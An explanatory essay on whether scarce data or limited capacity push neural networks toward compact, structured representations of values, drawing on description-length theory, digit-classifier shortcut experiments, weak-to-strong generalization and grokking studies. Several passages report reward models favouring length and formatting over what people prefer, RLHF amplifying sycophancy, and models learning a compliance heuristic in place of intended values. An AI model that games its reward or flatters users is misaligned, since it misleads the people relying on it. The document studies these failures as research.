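# Does Scarce Data Push Models Toward Structured Representations of Values?

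## What the claim says, and the kinds of scarcity it covers

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or approve of from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or text, so that an AI system can act on it. The wiki entry *Value Learning* credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 suggested an artificial agent that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood. Developers of current language models use a cruder method. They first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, or on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Such judgments take time and money, and they cover only a small part of the situations that arise in use, so the system's behaviour in the rest depends on how it generalizes.

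Some researchers think this shortage could be an advantage, because a learner with too little data, or too little room to store individual cases, has to find compact rules. They argue that the same pressure could give an AI system a structured representation of values, meaning an internal encoding of norms or preferences that uses a few reusable parts and so gives consistent judgments on cases absent from training. Some add that human preferences vary along only a few dimensions, which would make the compact encoding easier to find.

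The general idea has recent defenders outside the study of values. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that a network predicting time series needed a forced low-dimensional bottleneck to generalize beyond the kind of data it had trained on. Norms and preferences may not behave like time series, and much depends on what is scarce.

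### From a few cases to a rule

Suppose a child sees three incidents in a week. A cousin takes the larger share of a cake the two of them baked together, a boy jumps the queue at a slide, and a teacher punishes a whole class for what one pupil did. The next week the child watches a shopkeeper serve adults before children who had waited longer, and calls it unfair. Remembering the cake does not help the child judge the shopkeeper, so the child seems to have formed something like a rule, perhaps that people in the same position should get the same treatment.

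Real children do something close to this. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a short slideshow of an invented neighbourhood whose residents behaved either well or badly. The children then formed matching expectations about behaviour the slideshow hadn't covered, such as recycling. But they already had at least nine years of experience with neighbours, so the slideshow may only have helped them recognise which of several familiar patterns applied. Children can also quickly form a rule that nobody intended. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, three-year-olds inferred norms from an adult who had done nothing to indicate any, and then enforced them on others.

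The argument from scarcity has three steps. A learner with limited resources cannot store every case. A rule takes up less space than a list of the cases it covers. A rule also applies to cases that are not on the list.

"Room" here means description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule, or a rule plus the data it leaves unexplained. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats the block 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. A third falls between these two. It has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and knowing the proportion saves some space, but much of the detail must still be spelled out. Moral judgments presumably resemble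 this third case most closely, with regularities that people can state and many exceptions that they cannot derive from those regularities.

Whether a rule is shorter than a list depends on the number of cases. A rule stays the same length however many cases it covers, while a list grows with every entry. Listing three incidents may well take fewer bits than any serious statement of fairness, but listing three thousand will take more. With very few cases, brevity alone favours a bare list or a very crude rule. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) points out that minimizing only the rule's length gives an over-general model that fits the data badly. In the child's case, such a rule might be that everything older people do is unfair.

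The last step has a weakness of its own, since a rule that extends to new cases may extend wrongly. A shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a mathematical reason to expect shortcuts when data are few. Take a simple solution and a more complex one that fits better. An idealized Bayesian learner with *n* examples will prefer the simple solution for as long as

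*n* / log *n* < (extra complexity of the better solution) / (extra error per example of the simple one).

Above that threshold it switches. The result holds for Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer it as a guide to how real networks train, though these follow a different procedure. They worry that human values, with their edge cases and contingent rules, are more complex than some heuristic that complies with a developer's instructions on most training inputs. If so, the pressure toward compactness could lead a model to learn the heuristic instead of the values.

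### How networks learn, and what restrains them

Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Language models usually go through two phases of training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining phase, which produces a base model, and a later phase, which improves the model's performance on particular tasks. Fine-tuning is further training in this later phase.

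A network can fit its examples with a memorizing solution, which stores each one individually, or with a generalizing solution, which uses a rule that also holds for new cases. A network overfits when it captures accidental details of its examples and so does worse on new ones. Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to *n* points. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through all of them exactly, but it typically predicts the next point very badly.

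Regularization is any training pressure that penalizes or restricts complicated solutions. The most common form, weight decay, subtracts a small fraction of every weight's current value after each ordinary correction, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep increasing it. In the classical setting, with many passes over a limited dataset, this controls capacity and improves generalization. Han and colleagues point out that in modern pretraining, which is often a single pass over an enormous corpus, weight decay mainly keeps the optimization stable. Using weight decay therefore does not show that anything is forcing the model to compress.

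Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) permits only a small, low-dimensional change to a model's weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the method as replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W* + γ*BA*, where *W* stays fixed, γ is a constant, and *A* and *B* together contain far fewer numbers than *W*. The constraint on the change is looser than "low-rank" may suggest. Even at rank 1, the lowest setting, the matrices added to a model of eight billion parameters contain about three million parameters. Thinking Machines estimates that one of its reinforcement learning runs on mathematics problems supplied only about 320,000 bits of information.

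### Four kinds of scarcity

The word "scarcity" runs together four conditions that an experimenter can vary separately.

The simplest kind of scarcity is a shortage of examples, as when a child sees three incidents instead of three hundred. Many different rules fit three incidents, and the child can also easily remember all three without learning a rule. So a shortage of examples doesn't determine which rule the child learns, or whether the child learns one at all.

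Having few examples is easy to confuse with low task diversity, which means having few distinct tasks or situations in the training data. A child who sees three hundred quarrels, all of them over cake, has plenty of examples but almost no diversity, and a rule about cake covers everything the child has seen. One shared rule becomes more compact than a separate rule for each situation when the situations vary widely, so anyone who accepts the compression argument should expect low diversity to harm generalization rather than help it.

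Limited capacity is the kind of scarcity closest to what the argument describes. Capacity is how much a model can store or compute, and it depends mainly on the model's size. A network too small to store its training cases must find regularities in them or fail to fit them. It may fail because representing those regularities also takes capacity.

Regularization discourages complicated solutions without changing the data or the size of the model. The closest human parallel might be a person with an excellent memory who has to justify every verdict in one sentence. What counts as complicated depends on the method. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and low-rank fine-tuning rules out changes that need many independent directions. Neither measures the length of a moral rule, and a solution that is simple by one of these standards may be complicated by another.

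### The ratio of data to capacity

The amount of data and the size of the model matter largely in relation to each other. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compares them in bits. To memorize *n* labels, each with *V* equally likely values, a model has to store *n* log₂ *V* bits. Its capacity is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the GPT family. Dividing the bits in the data by the capacity gives the fraction of the capacity that memorization would use. One theory Morris and colleagues offer is that a model that can no longer store its examples one by one has to share information between them, which leads to generalization.

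Having few examples and having a small model are both called scarcity, but only a smaller model adds to the pressure toward structured representations that the argument relies on. Cutting the parameters a hundredfold leaves the model with a hundred times as many examples to store per parameter, while cutting the examples a hundredfold reduces that load by the same factor.

In value learning, ten thousand yes-or-no judgments contain at most 10,000 bits of labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, nearly three million times as much. This estimate is rough because pretraining has already used some of that capacity, and Song and Ye measured a constant of only about 0.785 in their own small networks. Even so, a small set of human judgments seems unlikely to force a large language model to compress by filling its capacity. The pressure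 to compress would have to come from regularization, from a limit on what fine-tuning may change, or from structure acquired in pretraining.

Large models tend to overfit when data is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty for having less distinct text grows with model size, and they rely on strong weight decay to limit overfitting. The ratio of model size to data doesn't fully determine whether a network memorizes or generalizes, however. Song and Ye observed small networks that generalized immediately even though they had room to memorize. They explain that training in those networks reached the general rule sooner than it could have memorized the cases.

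### What would count as a structured representation

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether a model has a structured representation of values. One is transfer to a held-out domain, a subject absent from the training data. If a model trained on disputes about sharing also makes sensible judgments about medical confidentiality, it has probably learned more than a list of disputes.

Another is the presence of a few shared internal components. For instance, researchers may find a single direction in a network's internal activity that shifts its judgments on many topics. This is weaker evidence of simplicity than it looks, because the direction works only through the parts of the network that respond to it, and those parts can be complex.

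The remaining test is whether a short description exists. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns this into a procedure. An algorithm takes a dataset of choices between pairs of answers and looks for a limited number of written principles that let a language model reconstruct those choices. The score is the percentage that match. A high score from a handful of principles shows that the dataset has a short description, though a network trained on the same dataset may still have memorized the choices. The description is also short only for a reader who already understands the words, as when a model that has read millions of pages about honesty is told "Be honest." Grünwald stresses that description length is always relative to a method of description, and that with small samples the choice of method can decide the result.

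A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that has learned to prefer whichever answer sounds more polite might do so through a single internal component, and its rule can be stated in one line, but it will fail in any domain where the cruel option is worded more politely. But a patchwork of separate habits may transfer well to a domain that resembles the old ones. A consistent model can also be wrong, since it could apply a compact set of bad values in every domain.

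The same kind of limit can affect behaviour and internal structure in opposite ways. In the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), restricting the capacity of communicating agents made their signals more regular, but models with larger hidden representations learned more regular ones. Part of the explanation is that changing the number of hidden dimensions changes both a model's capacity and the space in which the researcher measures regularity.

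## A digit classifier that changes its rule as data grow

A digit classifier lets an experimenter decide exactly which cues predict the right answer and then check which one the network uses, though the task has nothing to do with human values. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained a small network many times on datasets of different sizes. With few examples, the network used the digit's colour as a shortcut, and with more it used the digit's shape, which still works when conditions change. In another version of the task, still more data led it to abandon shape for a complicated cue that would fail in a new setting. The network's size and regularization stayed the same, so the scarce resource here is the number of examples.

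### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones would also fit. Marty and colleagues explain it through two-part description length. Imagine a sender who must transmit the correct labels of *N* images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender first transmits a rule *p*, which assigns a probability to every possible label of an image, and this takes *L*(*p*) bits. The sender then transmits the labels in a code built from those probabilities. A label to which the rule gave probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, so a label given 50% costs one bit, a label given 90% costs about 0.15 bits, and a label given 1% costs about 6.6. The whole message has length

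*L*(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the *N* examples, each an image *x* with its label *y*.

If the examples come independently from one source, the sum is on average *N* times the expected cost of a single label. That expected cost has two parts. One is the entropy *H*, the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. The other is the excess *D*(*p*), the bits wasted because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The expected length is therefore *L*(*p*) + *N* × (*H* + *D*(*p*)). Since *H* is the same for every rule, it has no effect on which rule gives the shortest message, and the quantity to minimize is

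*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*).

Plotted against *N*, each rule is a straight line that starts at height *L*(*p*) and rises with slope *D*(*p*). A crude rule starts low and rises steeply, while an accurate and complicated one starts high and rises slowly. The two lines cross at

*N* = (*L* of the complex rule − *L* of the simple rule) / (*D* of the simple rule − *D* of the complex rule).

The simple rule gives the shorter message below this number of examples, and the complex rule does above it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' condition for a Bayesian learner has the same form, but with *n* / log *n* in place of *N*, because in their theory the complexity penalty itself grows slowly with the data. The two notions of complexity also seem to agree in practice. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed language models from the open Pythia family by several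 methods and found that the Bayesian complexity measure closely tracked how compressible the models were.

### Measuring the length of a trained network

The term *L*(*p*) is hard to measure for a neural network. Counting the bits in its weights would greatly overstate what a large network has learned from a small dataset. Marty and colleagues instead use prequential coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this method with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with the same untrained network and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the network's current probabilities and sends it to Bob, and both train their copies on it. She then encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, although she never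 sent him any weights.

The early labels take more bits to send because the network still predicts badly. For each label, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits it would take under the finished network from the bits it took when Alice sent it. The sum of these differences is their estimate of *L*(*p*). On a plot of the network's loss against the number of examples, it is the area between the curve and its final level. In a made-up example, each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit, each of the next 100 takes 0.5 bits, and each one after that takes 0.2 bits. The estimated length is then 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.3 = 110 bits. In this sense, a simple rule is one the network learns from few examples. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained from scratch at exponentially spaced dataset sizes.

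The estimate is not rigorous, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be a bound. It is also typically several times larger than a stricter estimate, although the two correlate well. If it were too large by the same factor for every rule, all the predicted switching points would move by that factor and their order would stay the same. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports the method with a proof that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected excess is an upper bound on the description length of its weights. In the paper's experiments on two standard image datasets, the correlations between the excess and the generalization error were above 0.9.

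Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the next-token loss used to train language models to learn from examples in their input is equivalent to a prequential code. Reducing that loss therefore favours rules that are both simple and accurate.

### Colour, shape and watermark

The network classified 32-by-32-pixel images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was five or higher. Each image belonged to one of two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Colour therefore predicts the label only to the extent that one environment is more common than the other. Some images also carried a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge, drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to the environment. The watermark alone does not predict the label, but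 a network that has memorized which patterns belong to which environment can infer the label from the watermark and colour together.

In one experiment, Marty and colleagues let the network classify digits by colour or by shape, with no watermark. Three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape was always right. Because shape is the more accurate rule but also the longer one, the network should start with colour and switch to shape as the data grow.

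The other contest was between shape and the watermark. Here the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The colours followed the labels after flipping, so a network that could read the watermarks could get every label right. But each environment had 50 watermark patterns, and learning them all takes many examples. The network should therefore use shape at intermediate dataset sizes and the watermark at large ones.

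To predict each switch, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on data in which they had shuffled every cue except one, estimated the length of each network, and calculated where the lines crossed. To observe the switches, they trained networks on the full images, shuffled one cue at a time in the test set, and measured how much accuracy fell. The predicted and observed switches coincided in both cases. They repeated the comparison with different levels of noise in the colour and in the shape, and with between 1 and 100 watermarks per environment. The networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable. They switched away from shape with less data when shape was less reliable, and with more data when there were more watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

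Together the contests define a window of dataset sizes in which the robust rule, here the shape, gives the shortest message. In the notation above its edges are

*N*min = (*L*shape − *L*colour) / (*D*colour − *D*shape)

*N*max = (*L*watermark − *L*shape) / (*D*shape − *D*watermark).

The lower edge, *N*min, is the amount of data needed to rule out the shortcut. It resembles the critical dataset size above which a network trained on arithmetic favours a general rule over memorizing. A more even mix of environments lowers *N*min, even when the number of examples stays the same, because it makes colour a worse predictor. Above *N*max, more data of the same kind make the network less robust. Limiting the data can then act as a form of regularization, but only if the network has already passed the lower edge. There may also be no window at all, since *N*min can exceed *N*max. Marty and colleagues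 demonstrated the two edges in separate tasks, one without watermarks and one in which colour carried no information, so neither task shows a network entering the window and then leaving it.

They acknowledge that their theory assumes each candidate rule uses one kind of cue and ignores the others. Real tasks usually offer several partly reliable cues that interact, and the rule that compresses the data best may blend them. Their own networks blended cues near the switching points, shifting gradually from one to the other instead of jumping. The assumption fits human feedback especially badly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers, typically rely on several correlated spurious cues at once. The networks in the digit experiment were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because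 each estimate of length requires training from scratch many times.

The correlation of 0.976 has a narrower meaning than it may seem to, because Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule with the same kind of network whose choices they wanted to predict. They found that the speed at which a network learns each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when the cues compete. This result is useful but relative to that kind of network, in line with Grünwald's warning that description length depends on the method of description.

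### An invented example: refusing requests

The same calculation applies to a rule about conduct. Suppose a developer trains a model on annotators' decisions about which requests to refuse, and three rules fit those decisions to different degrees (all numbers here are invented). A keyword rule, which refuses any request containing a word such as "poison", takes 20 bits to state and wastes 0.5 bits per case. A harm-based rule, which refuses requests likely to lead to injury, takes 200 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per case. A rule that imitates each annotator's quirks takes 2,000 bits and wastes none.

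| Number of cases | Keyword rule | Harm-based rule | Imitation of quirks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 70 bits | 210 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 2,520 bits | 700 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 25,020 bits | 5,200 bits | 2,000 bits |

The harm-based rule gives a shorter description than the keyword rule above (200 − 20) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 450 cases. Imitation gives a shorter description than the harm-based rule above (2,000 − 200) / (0.1 − 0) = 18,000 cases. Between those numbers, the harm-based rule, which is presumably the one the developer wants, gives the shortest description. If storing a decision takes one bit and the decisions contain no randomness, a bare list of decisions is shorter than even the keyword rule below 40 cases.

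The range of data sizes over which the harm-based rule gives the shortest description depends on how compact the rule is. If the rule took 1,604 bits instead of 200, all three lines would meet at 3,960 cases, and if it took any more, it would not give the shortest description for any amount of data. If human values are long lists of exceptions, we should therefore expect this range to be narrow or empty.

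Marty and colleagues suggest that a complex rule takes fewer additional bits after pretraining, because the network has already absorbed structure that the rule needs. If pretraining cuts the harm-based rule to 50 bits, the first switch falls from 450 cases to (50 − 20) / 0.4 = 75. Donoway and colleagues explain how the reduction could be so large. If the right rule is already among the model's candidates, training only has to select it, and a single well-chosen example can eliminate all the others. Choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules takes 10 bits, however long each rule would be if written out. Training on a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave, before training on demonstrations might give a similar reduction.

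But pretraining may also shorten the description of rules that the developer doesn't want. A model trained on millions of people's opinions may be able to imitate particular annotators more easily, for example. If pretraining cut the description of the imitation rule to 500 bits as well, the second switch would come at 4,500 cases instead of 18,000.

Real safety data contain cues as crude as the keyword rule. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the benchmark's safety portion, apologetic refusal wording predicted the label correctly every time it appeared, with an odds ratio of 161. The search used no target model, so it doesn't show whether any model has learned the shortcut.

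### Two readings for human feedback

In the refusal example, the preference for short descriptions is a problem below 450 cases because it leads the model to track keywords instead of harm. Between 450 and 18,000 cases, it helps by keeping the model from copying the annotators' quirks. Researchers writing about human feedback have emphasized one effect or the other.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasize the harm simple heuristics could do, and argue that this worry applies even when the training data single out the right behaviour as the only perfect solution. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse. Their evidence is mostly theoretical, but they also cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These networks learned to solve regression problems from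 examples in their input, and during training they approached a simple solution before settling on a complex one. This supports the mechanism, since real training passed through the solutions in the order the theory suggests, but it doesn't support the pessimism, because the simple solution generalized and the complex one memorized.

Reward models offer evidence closer to the case of values. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of an answer, such as its length and formatting, had an average correlation of +0.36 with preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disfavoured. That looks like the substitution Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear, though it doesn't show that simplicity caused it. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that long answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers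 in preference datasets, so a model that learns to reward length is partly fitting its data.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the more hopeful reading, which is a conjecture. A pretrained model may already have strong concepts of the behaviour that developers want. The simplest fit to slightly faulty feedback might then be the intended behaviour, because a rule that also reproduced the annotators' mistakes would take longer to describe. Simplicity bias would then reduce the effect of errors in the feedback.

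Their main evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by much weaker ones and found that the students outperformed their supervisors. With an additional training term that encouraged confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, even though its supervisor was only a GPT-2-level model. Harris and colleagues also point to the finding that unsupervised training on task-related material, before the student saw any weak labels, reliably helped it recover the correct answers. The description-length account predicts this if such training shortens the description of the true concept.

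Weak-to-strong generalization has other possible explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theories that attribute it to the student's greater capacity, to stronger regularization, or to stopping training before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simplified case with abundant data and found that the student corrected weak labels early in training but could get worse with further training. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels alone left the students far short of their full abilities, and they warned that current methods of training on human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models.

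The formula for description length helps separate the errors that simplicity bias could remove from those it could not. Random slips by annotators belong to the entropy *H*, which adds the same amount to the description length under every rule. The quirks of individual annotators are predictable but take many bits to describe, so a model learns them only when the dataset is large. Simplicity bias could not remove a mistake that most annotators share and that takes few bits to describe, because learning the mistake reduces the model's excess description length, and the reduction grows with more data.

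Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a mistake of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that, in an idealized reward model with unlimited data and capacity, a systematic bias in the rewards reflects a bias in people's judgments. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five reward models tested were significantly sycophantic, though the four newer ones were much less so than the oldest.

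Harris and colleagues accept that shared errors are likely to persist, and their experiments support this. They propose attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example, and compare this method with ordinary training on the same faulty feedback. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on politically slanted articles. Ordinary training cut its even-handedness score from 82.0% to 49.8%, while their method reached 64.8%. In the other, a model with seven billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, with a reward that often favored accepting wrong answers. It accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% after ordinary training. Their method lowered the average to 21.6%, although three of its nine runs failed to overcome the model's initial sycophancy. Ordinary training did not remove the error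 in either experiment, despite what the models had learned in pretraining. Harris and colleagues deliberately made the errors systematic, so the results do not show how well simplicity bias handles scattered ones.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied tasks in which a background feature usually accompanies the right answer, as when most photographs of cows show pasture. They proved, for a simplified model of fine-tuning, that a student model can fail to improve on its supervisor even with unlimited labels if atypical cases are more common in one's data than in the other's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a student filters out some of its supervisor's errors and inherits others, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best. For human feedback, an annotator who makes many scattered mistakes may therefore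 be a better teacher than one who makes fewer mistakes but always in the same direction.

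## An arithmetic network that returns to memorizing

The digit classifier relied on a cruder rule when it had few examples. On tasks where no cruder rule works, a network with few examples may instead memorize the answers one by one. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With a modulus of 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

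In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on some of these pairs and tested them on the rest. They also took networks that had learned to add and trained them further on a small part of the same data, and those networks went back to memorizing. The size of the network never changed, so only examples were scarce.

### A rule that arrives late

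Grokking is generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2021. In one run by Varma and colleagues, the network answered every training pair correctly by step 200, but its error on the test pairs started to fall only around step 3,500. By step 6,000 it generalized well, with no change to the training data.

Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found the rule it had learned. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. To score a candidate answer *c* for the sum *a* + *b*, it adds up terms of the form

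cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

for a few frequencies ω, each a multiple of 2π/113. Every term equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. For a wrong answer, at least some of the terms are very likely to be much smaller. The rule works for all 12,769 pairs, whether or not they appeared in training.

### Why weight decay can replace a list with a rule

Varma and colleagues explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes the training pairs and one that applies the rule. A network that already gets every training pair right can still reduce its training error by raising the score of the right answer, which makes its predictions more confident. This usually takes larger weights, and weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore minimizes

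prediction error + (α / 2) × *P*²,

where α is the strength of weight decay and *P* is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. When the rule is more efficient than the list, training can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the list, even though both give the right answers on the training pairs. The delay arises because the network learns the rule more slowly.

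A simulation that replaced the circuits with two ready-made lookup tables matched this account's predictions. Test error fell late when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, never fell when the general table was less efficient, and fell immediately when both tables were equally quick to learn. Learning speed also matters in real networks. With moduli of 197 and 199, which have many more pairs to memorize, Song and Ye found no network size at which all ten runs generalized later than they memorized.

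Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of examples. Each new pair increases the size of the weights needed for the list but not for the rule. Two-part description length follows the same pattern, but it measures bits instead of weight size. With a handful of pairs, the list should need smaller weights than the rule. The critical dataset size is the point at which both need weights of the same size.

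To test this, Varma and colleagues measured each circuit separately. They trained some networks on pairs with random answers, which could only be memorized. To get networks that used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the cosine terms. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score, while the norm needed by the rule networks stayed flat. But results varied considerably between runs with different random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks did better than the rule networks.

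The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay does not change the critical dataset size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a given level of confidence the rule has a squared norm of 900, while memorizing adds 0.6 for every stored pair. Memorizing then has the smaller norm below 1,500 pairs, and the rule has the smaller norm above. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the crossing stays at 1,500. Stronger weight decay also lowers the network's scores, but in a simple layered network, shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the scores in the same proportion for either circuit, so the crossing still does not move.

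### Taking examples away

If the theory is right, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the dataset shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 pairs to 1,494 (about 3% to 12% of the total), with ten runs at each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The team calls this "ungrokking". It differs from the usual forgetting, in which new material displaces old, because every pair in the subset was also in the original training data.

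Accuracy dropped at the same point for every strength of weight decay tested, and the curves overlapped almost perfectly. Networks also returned to memorizing on nine other tasks, and on most of them the drop again did not depend on weight decay.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly finished at a middling test accuracy, and the main example stopped at 83%. Some of these plateaus may have been temporary. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data and then rose to 100%, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the others would also have generalized fully with more training. Their theory allowed for mixtures but didn't strictly require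 them, so this result supports it less than the return to memorizing does.

The critical size also depended on a network's history. Networks that had already learned the rule ended at about 70% accuracy when retrained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch reached that accuracy with about 2,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

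### How the theory has held up

Later experiments support the existence of a threshold, but its location varies between them. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained transformers with many different moduli and 50 random starts per condition. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few directions, rather than test accuracy. The change became sharper as the modulus grew and occurred at about 39% to 42% of all pairs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on sums of two products. With a modulus of 10, it failed to learn the rule in all ten runs with about 8% of the possible inputs, but learned it in all five runs with 40%. With a modulus of 7, 10% was enough.

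Bi and colleagues found a threshold well above the 6% to 16% of pairs at which Varma and colleagues saw middling accuracy, although both groups studied modular addition. Their measures differ, but the length of training probably matters too. The time a network takes to generalize rises extremely fast as the data shrink, so stopping training earlier gives a higher threshold. Ootani warns against relying on single runs. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs, though the overall success rate did not detectably change.

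Two newer results support the claim about what memorizing and learning the rule each require. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, with a modulus of 59, the norm at the moment of generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30% to 65%, as one would expect if the rule requires the same weight norm however many examples it covers. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) used a task taken from genetic sequence alignment, with four random bits attached to each answer. Networks took longer to memorize these bits as the dataset grew. They also learned the alignment rule fastest at an intermediate dataset size, so more data can slow learning even above the threshold.

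*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) qualifies the independence from weight decay. It compared 384 combinations of settings, each trained for at most 150,000 steps. Nearly all networks generalized when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Among the networks that generalized, doubling the data cut the time this took by a factor of about four, while doubling weight decay cut it by a factor of about 1.6. More data also partly made up for weaker weight decay.

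Kataria conjectures that with too little weight decay a network would keep memorizing indefinitely, but the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, too early to tell whether such a network learns the rule slowly or never learns it. Kataria's smallest training sets also contained 30% of the pairs, which made them far larger than the sets on which Varma's networks returned to memorizing. The two results are compatible if weight decay affects how quickly a network reaches the rule but not which solution is more efficient in the end, as Varma and colleagues expected. Training always stops at some point, so a developer would have to consider both how quickly a network learns the rule and which solution is more efficient.

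Too much weight decay causes other failures. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on one fixed dataset. Some networks generalized, some only memorized, and some fitted the training data but later lost that fit.

The most serious dispute is over whether weight decay is needed at all. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that without it, scores can grow so large that rounding errors erase the training signal. When they replaced the calculation that caused the errors, networks trained on 40% of the pairs generalized without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure,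 has an effect similar to weight decay. The growing weights show that a network can learn the rule without shrinking its weights overall, but they do not refute the idea of efficiency, which compares the norms two circuits need to produce the same scores.

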